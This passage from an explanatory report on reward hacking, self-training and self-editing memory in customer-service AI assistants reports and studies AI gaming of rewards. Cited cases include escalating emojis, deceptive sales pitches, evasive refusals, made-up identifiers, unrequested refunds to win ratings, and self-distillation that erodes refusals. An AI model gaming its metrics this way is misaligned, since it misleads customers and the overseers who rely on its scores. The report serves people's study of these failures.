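For each version, annotators compared how engaging replies were, and reward models learned to predict their choices. Meta then trained the chat model and tested it on randomly chosen users for seven days. It measured how regularly people used the characters (engagement breadth) and how much they used them if they used them at all (engagement depth). Seven of the eight released versions improved both. The eleventh version, for example, raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

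The twelfth version was the exception. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed, even though the reward model rated its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. For successful versions, that figure was 50–65%. An earlier warning sign was that on internal conversations, the reward model rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The new version also used far more emojis.

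Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of trouble. It also tries to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Meta based these limits on eight releases, one of which clearly failed, so another company shouldn't copy the numbers. Comparing results from two sources of conversations is more widely useful. The retailer could compare results on the kinds of customer messages it trained on with results on messages its staff wrote separately.

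Correcting the reward model may not be enough to remove a chat model's habit. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so Meta also began cleaning up the conversations it used for training.

Nie and colleagues also tried to predict user signals such as a thumbs-up or a decision to continue the conversation. They decided not to use these predictions directly in reinforcement learning because they found four biases:

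- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up often came at the end of a conversation, near flattery and goodbyes, much as Love reactions did in Meta's other study.
- Some kinds of conversation attracted far more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict approval from the topic without judging the reply.
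- The mood of earlier messages influenced the predictions more than the quality of the latest reply.

The first bias would push a model towards asking too few questions, the opposite direction from Cursor's reward. A company therefore has to check how its own signal treats questions, refusals and handovers, rather than assume that a particular exploit will appear. Meta kept two of the predictions, for continuing and for a thumbs-up, but used them only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning.

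Only some of this applies to customer service, because the products have different aims. Meta wants people to keep chatting, while a customer with a cracked lamp wants to finish quickly. If the retailer's assistant needs ten messages to arrange a refund, engagement increases even though the service has got worse. Meta's experience is useful for recognising over-optimization, but a support team shouldn't adopt engagement as its target.

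### Winning sales, votes and attention

An assistant may also learn to mislead if false claims help it win. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion weights. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for candidates, or social media posts about news articles. Simulated audiences with 20 different personalities chose between two messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In the training version shown below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

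The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. Another language model judged whether messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Goal | Model | Gain | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Votes | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
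| Votes | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Attention | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Attention | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger by reporting relative changes. For instance, it reports that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6%, which is an increase of about three percentage points. The abstract also pairs some gains with rises in deception from a different model or training method.

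In the table, success and deception don't always rise together. Qwen became more deceptive about products but gained almost nothing in sales, while Llama gained attention and became less deceptive. Real people found the trained Llama's sales pitches more persuasive in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that test didn't measure whether false claims were the reason.

Even a small increase in misleading replies would matter to a busy shop. If the retailer rewarded its assistant for persuading customers to keep a product, and the rate of misleading replies rose by 0.32 percentage points, as it did in Llama's sales pitches, about 190 more of its 60,000 monthly conversations would contain one. To detect this, the retailer would have to check the assistant's claims against the product descriptions and the returns policy, because comparing sales figures couldn't reveal it.

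### Avoiding difficult requests

An assistant can also improve its score by avoiding work. Shopify found this while training Sidekick, which helps merchants run their online shops. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* (2025) explains that the company used GRPO with rewards from software that checked whether Sidekick's output followed the required format and from model judges that assessed its meaning.

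Sidekick learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting hard tasks. It also made up identifiers and used values the system didn't allow. When a merchant asked for customers whose accounts were enabled, it searched for the tag "enabled" instead of checking the account status. Such a search looks reasonable and may run without an error, but it finds the wrong customers.

Shopify had already calibrated its judges carefully, raising their agreement with people from almost nothing to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. The model still learned to exploit gaps in the grading during training. The format checks were about 93% accurate, so in a group of 16 replies, the chance of at least one wrong verdict would be 69% if the errors were independent. After Shopify raised the accuracy to about 99%, the same calculation gives 15%.

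The company also improved the judges, whose correlation with human judgements rose from 0.66 to 0.75. After all these repairs, whole conversations were only as good as those from the version trained with supervised fine-tuning. A company comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning should include the work of repairing its rewards.

T-Tech's customer support assistant shows how a reward can discourage both evasive answers and made-up ones. Stoianov and colleagues scored each reply on precision, meaning how well the evidence the assistant had retrieved supported its claims. They also scored coverage, meaning how many of the verified claims in a human agent's reply also appeared in the assistant's. The table compares rewards based on one or both scores with the final reward, which added several penalties and a bonus for looking things up. "Flagged answers" are those in which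 a model judge found unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules.

| Reward | Flagged answers | Customer's need addressed | Requests given a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision and coverage, equally | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding precision alone encouraged short, evasive replies, because they contain few claims that could be false, while rewarding coverage alone encouraged the assistant to add claims without checking them.

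The final reward is built around

*p*(0.3 + 0.7*c*),

where *p* is precision and *c* is coverage, which Stoianov and colleagues lower if the reply misses the customer's need. A fully supported reply that covers none of the expected facts earns 0.3. A complete reply whose precision is only 0.5 earns 0.5, and a complete, fully supported reply earns 1. Because precision multiplies everything else, the assistant can't make up for false claims by adding more detail.

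Even a reward meant to prevent gaming can cause it. In early training runs by Stoianov and colleagues, the assistant almost stopped consulting the company's documents and answered from memory. They added a bonus for finding the relevant passages, and the share of flagged answers fell from 32.5% to 26.7%. When they doubled the bonus, the share rose to 30.7%. They suggest that the assistant could then reach the maximum reward with a less accurate reply.

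The researchers also tried rewarding replies that followed the structure and tone of good human answers. In direct comparisons against a template, a model judge chose this version over the final one 74.2% of the time, and people who had checked the judge agreed with it reasonably well. But with real customers, this version closed only 78.6% of conversations without a human agent, compared with 84.4% for the final version. The judge measured style accurately, but style was a poor guide to whether customers still needed a person.

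In a later eight-day test, the final version raised the share of conversations closed without a human agent from 63.3% to 80.8%. Although more customers giving up could also raise that share, gaming is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the other measures improved too. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and staff time per customer fell by 30.4%. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new assistant's conversations and 25.9% of the old one's. The test changed the documents, tools and model together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

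### Pairing each measure with a second one

The retailer can do the same by pairing each business figure with another that would get worse if the assistant gamed the first. In the table, containment is the share of conversations that end without a human agent. The exploits are predictions based on the cases above and how each figure is calculated.

| Measure | Likely exploit | Second measure that exposes it |
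|---|---|---|
| Containment | Asking for more details whenever a customer requests a person | Share of such requests that reach a person within two messages |
| Handling time | Giving incomplete answers or ending the conversation early | Total time spent on the problem over seven days, across all channels |
| Assumed resolution | Giving vague assurances that leave the customer nothing to ask | Share of these cases in which the order record shows the right outcome |
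| Confirmed resolution | Promising an action to earn a "thank you" | Share of promised actions that the company's records confirm |
| Share of replies without errors | Refusing or handing over difficult requests | Share of requests within the assistant's remit that it answers fully |
| Drafts that staff send unchanged | Writing bland drafts that are easy to accept | Repeat contact after staff send a draft |

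Handling time can fall while the total time spent on each problem rises. Suppose the assistant spends an average of six minutes on a conversation, and 10% of customers come back and need twelve minutes with a human agent. Each problem takes an average of 7.2 minutes, including 1.2 minutes of staff time. After training, the assistant needs only four minutes, but 30% of customers come back. Handling time has fallen by a third, but the average total has risen to 7.6 minutes, including 3.6 minutes of staff time.

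Adding a second measure won't catch every exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes wordiness, flattery and made-up reasoning as strategies that work together. An assistant that gives a long, friendly and false explanation of a refund delay might keep both handovers and repeat contacts low for several days. Only someone who checks the explanation against the order record would find the problem.

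A second measure also becomes less trustworthy once it is part of the reward. If the retailer penalises repeat contact within seven days, the assistant may learn to tell customers to wait ten days before writing again. The retailer can still add such a penalty if it improves the service, but it should keep at least one check, such as the audits of random conversations, out of training.

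## Letting the model train on its own outputs and judgements

The retailer's human agents would need about 190 hours to annotate 2,000 conversations. A language model can write and grade that many replies in minutes, which is why many developers let a model produce its own training data. The usual method is rejection sampling with a model judge, which selects the best replies according to written principles. The judge is often the same model that wrote the replies. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines this method and a variant in which the judge's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

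Anthropic's Constitutional AI made the approach well known in 2022. A model criticised and rewrote its own replies using a list of principles, then chose between pairs of replies, and those choices trained a reward model. In 2024, researchers at Meta went further with "self-rewarding" models, which wrote replies, scored them and trained on the resulting preference pairs for several rounds. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a judge earlier, while the model is still learning general language from large text collections. Replacing a fine-tuned Llama 3 judge with the larger GPT-OSS-120B raised the trained model's writing quality score from 72.1 to 84.3.

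### What the judge adds

Suppose 80% of the assistant's replies are right, and the judge passes 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 replies, 76 right ones and 6 wrong ones pass, so 93% of the training set is right. But if the judge shares the model's errors, it may pass 95% of the wrong replies too. Then 76 right and 19 wrong replies pass, and the training set is still 80% right. This could happen if the model and the judge both misread the same ambiguous sentence about damaged goods.

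In general,

right / wrong after judging = (right / wrong before) × (*a* / *b*),

where *a* is the share of right replies that pass and *b* is the share of wrong ones. A strict judge that passes only 50% of right replies and 5% of wrong ones would produce a training set that is 98% right, at the cost of discarding half the good replies. Since new replies are cheap, that is often a good trade.

A second round usually helps less. Suppose the 6 wrong replies that passed all promise a refund within 24 hours, an error this judge never catches. If the new model makes this error as often as it appears in the training set, 7.3% of its replies will contain the promise. The judge passes all of these replies and 95% of the correct ones, so the next training set is 92.3% correct, down slightly from 92.7%.

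Song and colleagues call the improvement from selection the generation-verification gap. It is the accuracy of the selected replies minus that of all replies, which here was about 13 percentage points in the first round. They measured it by having open models write 128 answers to each question and grade them. On school mathematics, most medium-sized and large models could improve their own data, but the smallest could not. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. Afterwards, a model was more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to find the right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had rejected rare but correct answers.

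Combining different checks helped. One small model gained 5.3 points with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", 2.8 with a reasoned score, and 7.7 when only the answers that passed both checks were kept.

### When checking is no easier than answering

Self-training depends on the judge recognising right answers that the model often fails to give. The largest models could do this with small sudoku puzzles. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its answers added 17 points. On factual questions, the same model was right 41% of the time, but selection added at most 0.3 points, since a model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either.

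Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found an exception for facts that a model has only partly learned. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and all eight could recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training.

They also found a problem for companies whose policies change. When they replaced the facts with new ones and continued training, the models gave the new answers but, when asked to check answers, accepted both the new and the old. If the retailer extends its limit for damaged goods from 30 days to 45 and retrains its model, the model may correctly write "45 days" but still approve replies that say 30. The retailer should therefore give the judge the current policy and the order record rather than rely on what the model learned in training.

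Developers can also train without a judge by treating the model's most common answer as correct, a method that *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) examines. This works if the model is usually right. But if it handles a kind of damage claim correctly only 40% of the time, the majority of fifteen independent attempts will be right 21% of the time. Training on the majority would then make wrong refusals more common.

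An outside judge can provide information the model lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, filtered by a judge. The final images looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 originals. Without the judge, the images deteriorated badly.

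Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining eventually moves the model to the judge's estimate. The judge's strictness affects only how fast the model reaches that estimate. Early rounds help because they remove random errors, but later rounds can undo the gain if the judge is biased. By analogy, if the retailer's judge wrongly puts the limit for damaged goods at 25 days, the assistant may first become more consistent and then settle on that figure.

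### Judges that favour their own writing

A judge can also be biased towards its own way of writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models answer medical questions and rank one another's answers. The researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the rank that outside judges gave the same answer, since a judge that prefers its own answer may be right. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did.

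Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so there is little to gain from hiding the names. Removing the written grading criteria didn't weaken the bias, and the researchers doubt that better criteria would control it. They suggest that judges may recognise a familiar style or favour the kinds of evidence they would have chosen.

A judge may be biased even when it is a different model from the one being trained. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family, and even unrelated models that behave similarly. So a larger version of the retailer's model might catch more errors but still reward the same phrasing. To measure this, the retailer can have two or three models from other developers rank a few hundred of the same replies, and check any large disagreement against human reviewers' verdicts.

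### Why rare cases disappear first

Even without a biased judge, a model that trains on its own output can lose variety. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a damaged gift sent abroad, and the retailer trains each new version on 1,000 conversations that the previous version generated. There is a 37% chance that none of them will concern such a gift. If that happens and the next version learns only from those conversations, neither it nor any later version will ever produce a conversation about one.

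Models can degrade when they are trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. At first, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text written by the previous version, and its predictions of real text got worse. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

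Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the alarming results came from discarding the earlier data. They trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new collection, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors rose with every round. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell.

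A simple statistical model shows why. If each round replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add 10 units. If the data accumulate, the output of round *i* makes up only about 1/*i* of the training set, and its contribution to the squared error is about 1/*i*². The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …,

which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. Having more data isn't enough by itself. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is 2.9 after ten rounds and has no upper limit.

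Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Later papers reach different conclusions about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), summarising this line of research, reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term "model collapse", argues that errors can stay bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero.

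Much of the disagreement comes from the studies making different comparisons. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and tests whether the model is worse than one trained on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep every real example and test whether errors keep growing. A company can avoid ever-growing errors by keeping all its real examples, but it should still check whether adding synthetic ones gives a better model than training without them.

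Rare cases need separate protection, because a random 10% of the real data may contain none of them. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses data from one training round to estimate how likely a rare kind of case is to vanish in later rounds, when every round includes a fixed quota of fresh real data. The retailer could set quotas by type of request, such as at least 50 real conversations about damaged gifts in each training set.

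### Accepted drafts that return as human work

A company can create such a loop without knowing it. The assistant drafts a reply, a human agent sends it unchanged, and the log records it as the agent's work. Later, someone exports the log as examples of good human service and trains the assistant on its own writing. If the retailer's staff sent drafts as often as the staff in the Taobao experiment did, about 8,800 of its 40,000 assisted conversations a month would contain at least one such reply.

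There seems to be little direct research on this loop, but it is probably less dangerous than the training setups in experiments on model collapse, because human agents reject some bad drafts and still write many replies themselves. The main danger is errors that staff tend to miss or even like.

Suppose 10% of drafts promise a refund within 24 hours, when refunds actually take five working days. The promise sounds helpful, so staff accept 60% of these drafts but only 50% of the others. If the retailer trains each version only on accepted drafts, and each version reproduces what it was trained on, the share of drafts with the false promise rises to 12% after one update and 41% after ten. If half of each training set instead consists of staff-written replies that give the correct time, the share falls below 1% after five updates.

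For a rare error, the condition for shrinking is

*m* < *b* / *a*,

where *m* is the share of accepted drafts in the training data, *a* is the rate at which staff accept drafts with the error, and *b* is the rate for other drafts. Here, accepted drafts must make up less than 50/60, or 83%, of the data. If staff accepted the faulty drafts twice as often as the others, the limit would be 50%. The calculation assumes that the replies staff write themselves never contain the error, which becomes less likely if they learn their phrasing from the drafts.

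The best time to mark these records is when the agent presses "send". Working out later who wrote a reply is much harder, and *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains synthetic text. The software should store the draft, the final reply, the assistant's version number and whether the agent saw the draft before writing. It should also store how much of the draft the agent kept, because an "edited" reply may be 95% the assistant's work.

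| What the human agent did | How to label the reply | How to use it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it without seeing a draft | Human | Keep permanently, with quotas for rare requests |
| Discarded the draft and wrote a new reply | Human, draft seen | Keep, and pair it with the discarded draft |
| Edited the draft | Mixed, with the share that survived | Use mainly as a preference pair |
| Sent the draft unchanged | Model-written, human-approved | Check against company records and cap the share |

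No study establishes the right cap. The retailer could start at 20%, so a training set of 10,000 replies would contain at most 2,000 accepted drafts. It could also hide the draft in a random 2% of assisted conversations, which would provide 800 independent examples a month. Accepted drafts should also stay out of the fixed test set, because otherwise each new version would score higher for agreeing with an old one.

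The assistant can also end up reusing its own output through documents. If staff publish help articles it drafted, its search will later retrieve them as sources. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes how a model's answers become less varied when it retrieves documents it wrote. Articles therefore need the same labels as replies, and someone has to check each claim against the original policy.

### Losing the ability to refuse

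Self-training can also weaken behaviour that the training doesn't target. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after self-training, and ran separate experiments on memory, tools and workflows. Most of the self-trained models came from Absolute-Zero, a system in which one model invents programming problems and tries to solve them. Software checks the answers by running the code, so the training needs no human examples.

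The table shows how often each model responded safely to harmful requests. The last column gives the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5.

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
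| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell, while the models generally got better at mathematics and programming. The smaller coding model, for example, rose from 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics test.

Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions that model had generated. When they fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, its HarmBench score fell even further, to 52.25%. They suspect that the pressure to optimise for one task caused the decline, though this comparison shows only that the training method matters. Filtering the examples for harmful content wouldn't have helped in either case.

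The researchers repaired some of the damage by further training the smaller general model on 1,000 preference pairs about safety. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. On a test of 400 requests, it recovered 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the decline across all 14 scores.

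In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families refused 96–99% of harmful requests before self-training, but only about 70–75% after 500 steps. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, so even a short run needs checking.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) produced a larger loss with even less training material. Self-distillation trains a model to reply as it would if its input contained some extra text. They used 20 harmful requests that their models refused, with only the word "Excellent" as the extra text. After each update, the new model became the teacher for the next.

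In the version with the strongest effect, the share of harmful requests answered on a separate test rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. This is probably because the extra word slightly changes how a reply begins, and each round amplifies the change until the model no longer opens with a refusal. The effect was larger in bigger models and didn't appear when the extra text was "Do not help with my request".

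In a related experiment closer to customer service, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the fixed word with messages from simulated users who accepted and praised the refusals. The setup was similar to Kleine Buening and colleagues' method of learning from follow-up messages. The share of harmful requests that Qwen3 answered still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. At the retailer, training on a customer's "Thanks for being clear" after a correct refusal might likewise weaken later refusals, although nobody has tested this with refunds.

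The figures show a bad case because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from the point in training when each model was most harmful, excluding models that had started to write nonsense. Harmless requests chosen at random didn't cause the problem, but mixing them with the harmful ones gave no protection against it. Harmless requests that the researchers selected for their effect did cause the problem.

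A company that uses self-training should therefore test the model's refusals after every round, including ordinary ones such as turning down a late refund request. The test needs many questions because a model's answers vary even when nobody has changed it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that this variation caused more noise than the judge's mistakes did, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge.

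## Letting the assistant rewrite its own instructions and memory

A program can also change an assistant's behavior without training, by adding notes to the model's input or editing the instructions there. The table shows what such a program might write after the assistant wrongly refuses the refund for the cracked lamp and a human agent grants it the next day.

| What the program writes | What the lamp conversation adds | What could go wrong |
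|---|---|---|
| A stored case | The customer's message, the refusal and the later refund | Search retrieves the case for someone who changed their mind |
| A lesson | "For damaged goods, apply the damage rule before the change-of-mind rule" | The lesson leaves out the 30-day limit |
| New instructions | A reworded refund procedure that scores better on past conversations | The new wording scores better because it refunds too readily |
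| A tool | A short program that counts the days since delivery | The assistant later uses it with the order date |

The assistant can do this writing itself, or a second AI can read its conversations, diagnose failures and propose the edits.

### Adding notes instead of rewriting them

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested a method that keeps lessons as a growing list of short entries. One model carries out three steps:

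1. Generate: the model attempts a task and marks which existing entries helped or misled it.
2. Reflect: it examines the attempt and draws lessons from what worked and what failed.
3. Curate: it turns the lessons into new entries, and ordinary program code adds them to the list.

Each entry carries counts of how often it has helped or harmed, and software removes near-duplicates.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email and file storage, the notes raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. The reflection step had access to the correct answers in that test. When it had only signals such as whether the code had run, the score still reached 57.2%. GEPA, a method that searches for one good set of instructions, reached 46.4%. A simpler version of the new method, without the separate reflection step or repeated passes through the examples, reached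 55.1%, so keeping detailed notes accounted for most of the gain.

The method depends on reliable feedback. In a test of labelling items in financial documents, the model started at 70.7% accuracy and updated its notes as it worked. Its accuracy rose to 76.7% when it could learn from the correct answers but fell to 67.3% without them. A refund assistant that can check the order record is closer to the first case, while one that sees only star ratings is closer to the second.

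Zhang and colleagues chose small additions because of a failure they saw in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that lets a model rewrite all its notes after every task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes. A retailer's assistant could similarly reduce several hundred refund exceptions to a paragraph about being polite and following the policy in a single rewrite. No error would appear, because the new notes would still be valid text. One safeguard is to block any automatic rewrite that shortens the notes by more than, say, a fifth until someone has read it.

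Long notes don't have to cost much more to use. In one test, the model provider could reuse 91.8% of the input from earlier requests, which cut input costs by 82.6%.

### When notes pile up

Keeping every memory can also hurt performance. *Hippo* (2026) tested a system that stored experience from successful and failed attempts without consolidating it. The system improved at first, but its performance eventually fell below that of the same system with no memory.

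*EvoRec* (2026) found a milder version of this in a system that recommends products and services. After a failed recommendation, the system writes a lesson and then replays the case. In one example, it overlooked signs that a user was short of money and so missed a phone rental with no deposit. The new lesson was to connect a tight budget with low upfront costs, and it didn't name any product. The system marked the lesson as verified only after the replay put the rental among its top suggestions. With all safeguards in place, the system's gain grew from 2.4% to 2.9% in three days. When the researchers removed one safeguard, the gain shrank from 2.1% to 1.5% over four days as misleading lessons accumulated.

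A wrong lesson can also keep the assistant from finding evidence against it. If the retailer's assistant records that customers who mention a courier are usually lying, it will refuse their claims and never find out that some were true. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this self-reinforcing error and describes a remedy in which each lesson must cite the specific past cases that support it. This makes baseless lessons less likely and shows a reviewer what to check, but it doesn't help if the cited cases have misleading ratings.

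Better notes can't fix every failure. In *Reglos* (2026), a separate coding model proposes patches to the software that selects a personal assistant's memories, and a fixed evaluator scores each patch. The largest share of the memory-related errors the researchers traced were bad decisions made with the right evidence already in view. If the retailer's assistant has the damage rule in front of it and still refuses the lamp refund, a second copy of the rule probably won't help.

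### An AI that edits the assistant

Decagon, which sells customer service assistants, launched a product called Duet Autopilot in June 2026. According to Jiang (2026), in *Introducing Duet Autopilot*, it reads production conversations, looks for the causes of poor ones and proposes changes to the assistant's written procedures. The lamp conversation would probably pass through it like this:

1. Autopilot picks out the conversation because the customer had to turn to a human agent.
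2. It traces the refusal to a refund procedure that never asks why the customer is returning the item.
3. It adds the question to the procedure.
4. It replays the lamp conversation with the new procedure and runs a wider set of several hundred test conversations.
5. If the new procedure also refunds someone who changed their mind on day 50, a test fails and Autopilot revises the edit.
6. A person sees the original problem, the exact edit and the test results, and decides whether to release it.

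In its press release, Decagon (2026) lists regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works, as a separate part of the fourth step. Clients can also put procedures off limits. Salesforce makes a similar case for self-improving assistants, arguing that patches written by human experts can't keep up with changes in how people use an assistant.

The tests need the closest examination because Autopilot updates the wider test set itself as it processes new conversations. These updates keep the set relevant, but they can hide slow drift in the assistant's behavior. If the assistant has started refunding late returns, later test cases may include those refunds as normal behavior. To detect that drift, the retailer would need a fixed test set that Autopilot can't read or edit.

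Autopilot also keeps revising a change until it passes, which gives a bad change several chances to pass. If each harmful edit has a 5% chance of passing the tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will pass. A final test on conversations not used in the revisions would catch many of these.

### What Decagon's benchmarks can show

Decagon published its own benchmark with the launch. *DuetBench* (Lin, 2026) reports that Autopilot passed 93% of 90 diagnostic tasks, such as finding out why customer satisfaction had dropped, while recently certified Decagon employees averaged 83%. Another 44 harder tasks required building a working procedure and its tools from untidy design documents. Autopilot passed 45.5% of these, and people given three hours passed 23%.

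These results are good evidence that Autopilot can find a fault and write a plausible repair, but they provide little evidence about drift. Decagon designed the tasks, ran them in simulated companies with artificial customers and chose the people for comparison. A benchmark of separate tasks also can't show what happens to an assistant after a hundred accepted edits, each of which passed its own tests.

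At first, only 58% of the simulated conversations that Autopilot generated as tests were accurate. This rose to 88% after Autopilot criticised and corrected them, which would still leave about 36 wrong tests in a set of 300. *DuetBench-2* (Lin, 2026) reports that by September, 96% of the simulations met Decagon's quality standard and the model judge grading them was 99.5% accurate.

The second benchmark also includes results from real clients. At one very large company, the resolution rate rose from 30% to 55% through many changes worth one or two percentage points each, and customer satisfaction improved. But Lin describes no comparison group, doesn't define a resolution and gives no figures for repeat contact. At another client, Autopilot flagged the assistant for handing over account-recovery requests too quickly. Its edit raised deflection, the share of customers who never reach a human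 agent, by 19.4% in that part of the procedure. Deflection doesn't distinguish customers who recovered their accounts from those who gave up.

Lin also reports that after 30 days, clients had fully reversed or removed fewer than 15% of Autopilot's changes. But only about half were fully intact after a week, so people were still rewriting much of what they had approved.

Human approval is the main safeguard, and it may be weakening. In Jiang (2026), *Autopilot in production*, a manager at one client says his team consistently accepts almost all of Autopilot's suggestions. This may be because the suggestions are good, or because they have become so routine that nobody reads them closely. The retailer could find out which by occasionally adding a deliberately faulty edit to the queue, such as one that drops the 30-day limit, and counting how many reviewers notice.

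Jiang expects people to spend less time judging single changes and more time setting objectives. A client can specify which measure, such as deflection, satisfaction or handling time, takes priority when two possible improvements conflict. That choice matters as much as the reward does in reinforcement learning. If the retailer puts deflection first, Autopilot will tend to find edits that keep customers away from staff, and each edit may look reasonable on its own.

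Reviewers' corrections also feed back into how Autopilot works. It could therefore learn to propose edits that reviewers like, just as models trained on ratings learn to write replies that customers like. Decagon said in its press release that this feedback makes performance improve "exponentially". Three months later, Lin wrote that the company had yet to measure how much each cycle improves the next.

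### Refunds nobody asked for

Researchers saw harmful feedback loops in text-only systems before these products existed. In 2024, Pan and colleagues showed that a model with fixed weights could make its tweets more engaging by building on its earlier ones, but that the tweets also became more toxic.

Shao and colleagues, whose self-trained models lost some of their ability to refuse, found a similar problem in customer service. They told a model to count an interaction as successful if the customer's satisfaction score was at least 90 out of 100. They then gave it an invented memory in which refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy had succeeded only 2% of the time. In one stored case, a customer asked about the return policy but instead received a refund they hadn't requested. The customer thanked the assistant and gave it a score of 99.

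When a new customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini-2.5-Pro refunded their most recent order in full, citing the success rates and the stored case. Its instructions implied that only customer satisfaction mattered, and on that basis its reasoning was sound.

The researchers built 40 such cases in service, sales, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three failures. Across seven leading models, about 72% of replies on average were unsafe, serving the rating at the expense of the user or the company, while none were unsafe without the memory. The memories were far more lopsided than most real ones, so the result shows how strongly a biased memory can steer a model, but not how often companies have one.

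A second experiment let the memory build up by itself. One copy of a model played the customers and another played the assistant, which stored each rating. Every ten conversations, the researchers asked ten test questions. The assistant's behaviour was stable for 50 conversations but had collapsed by the 60th. Between those two tests, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good scores. This was a single run with few test questions, but the abruptness is plausible because a model reads only a handful of retrieved cases before it replies. One striking success can therefore outweigh thousands of ordinary conversations that aren't retrieved. The retailer's assistant handles about 2,000 conversations a day without human help, so it could be granting bad refunds habitually within hours of the first one.

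### The 2026 repeat

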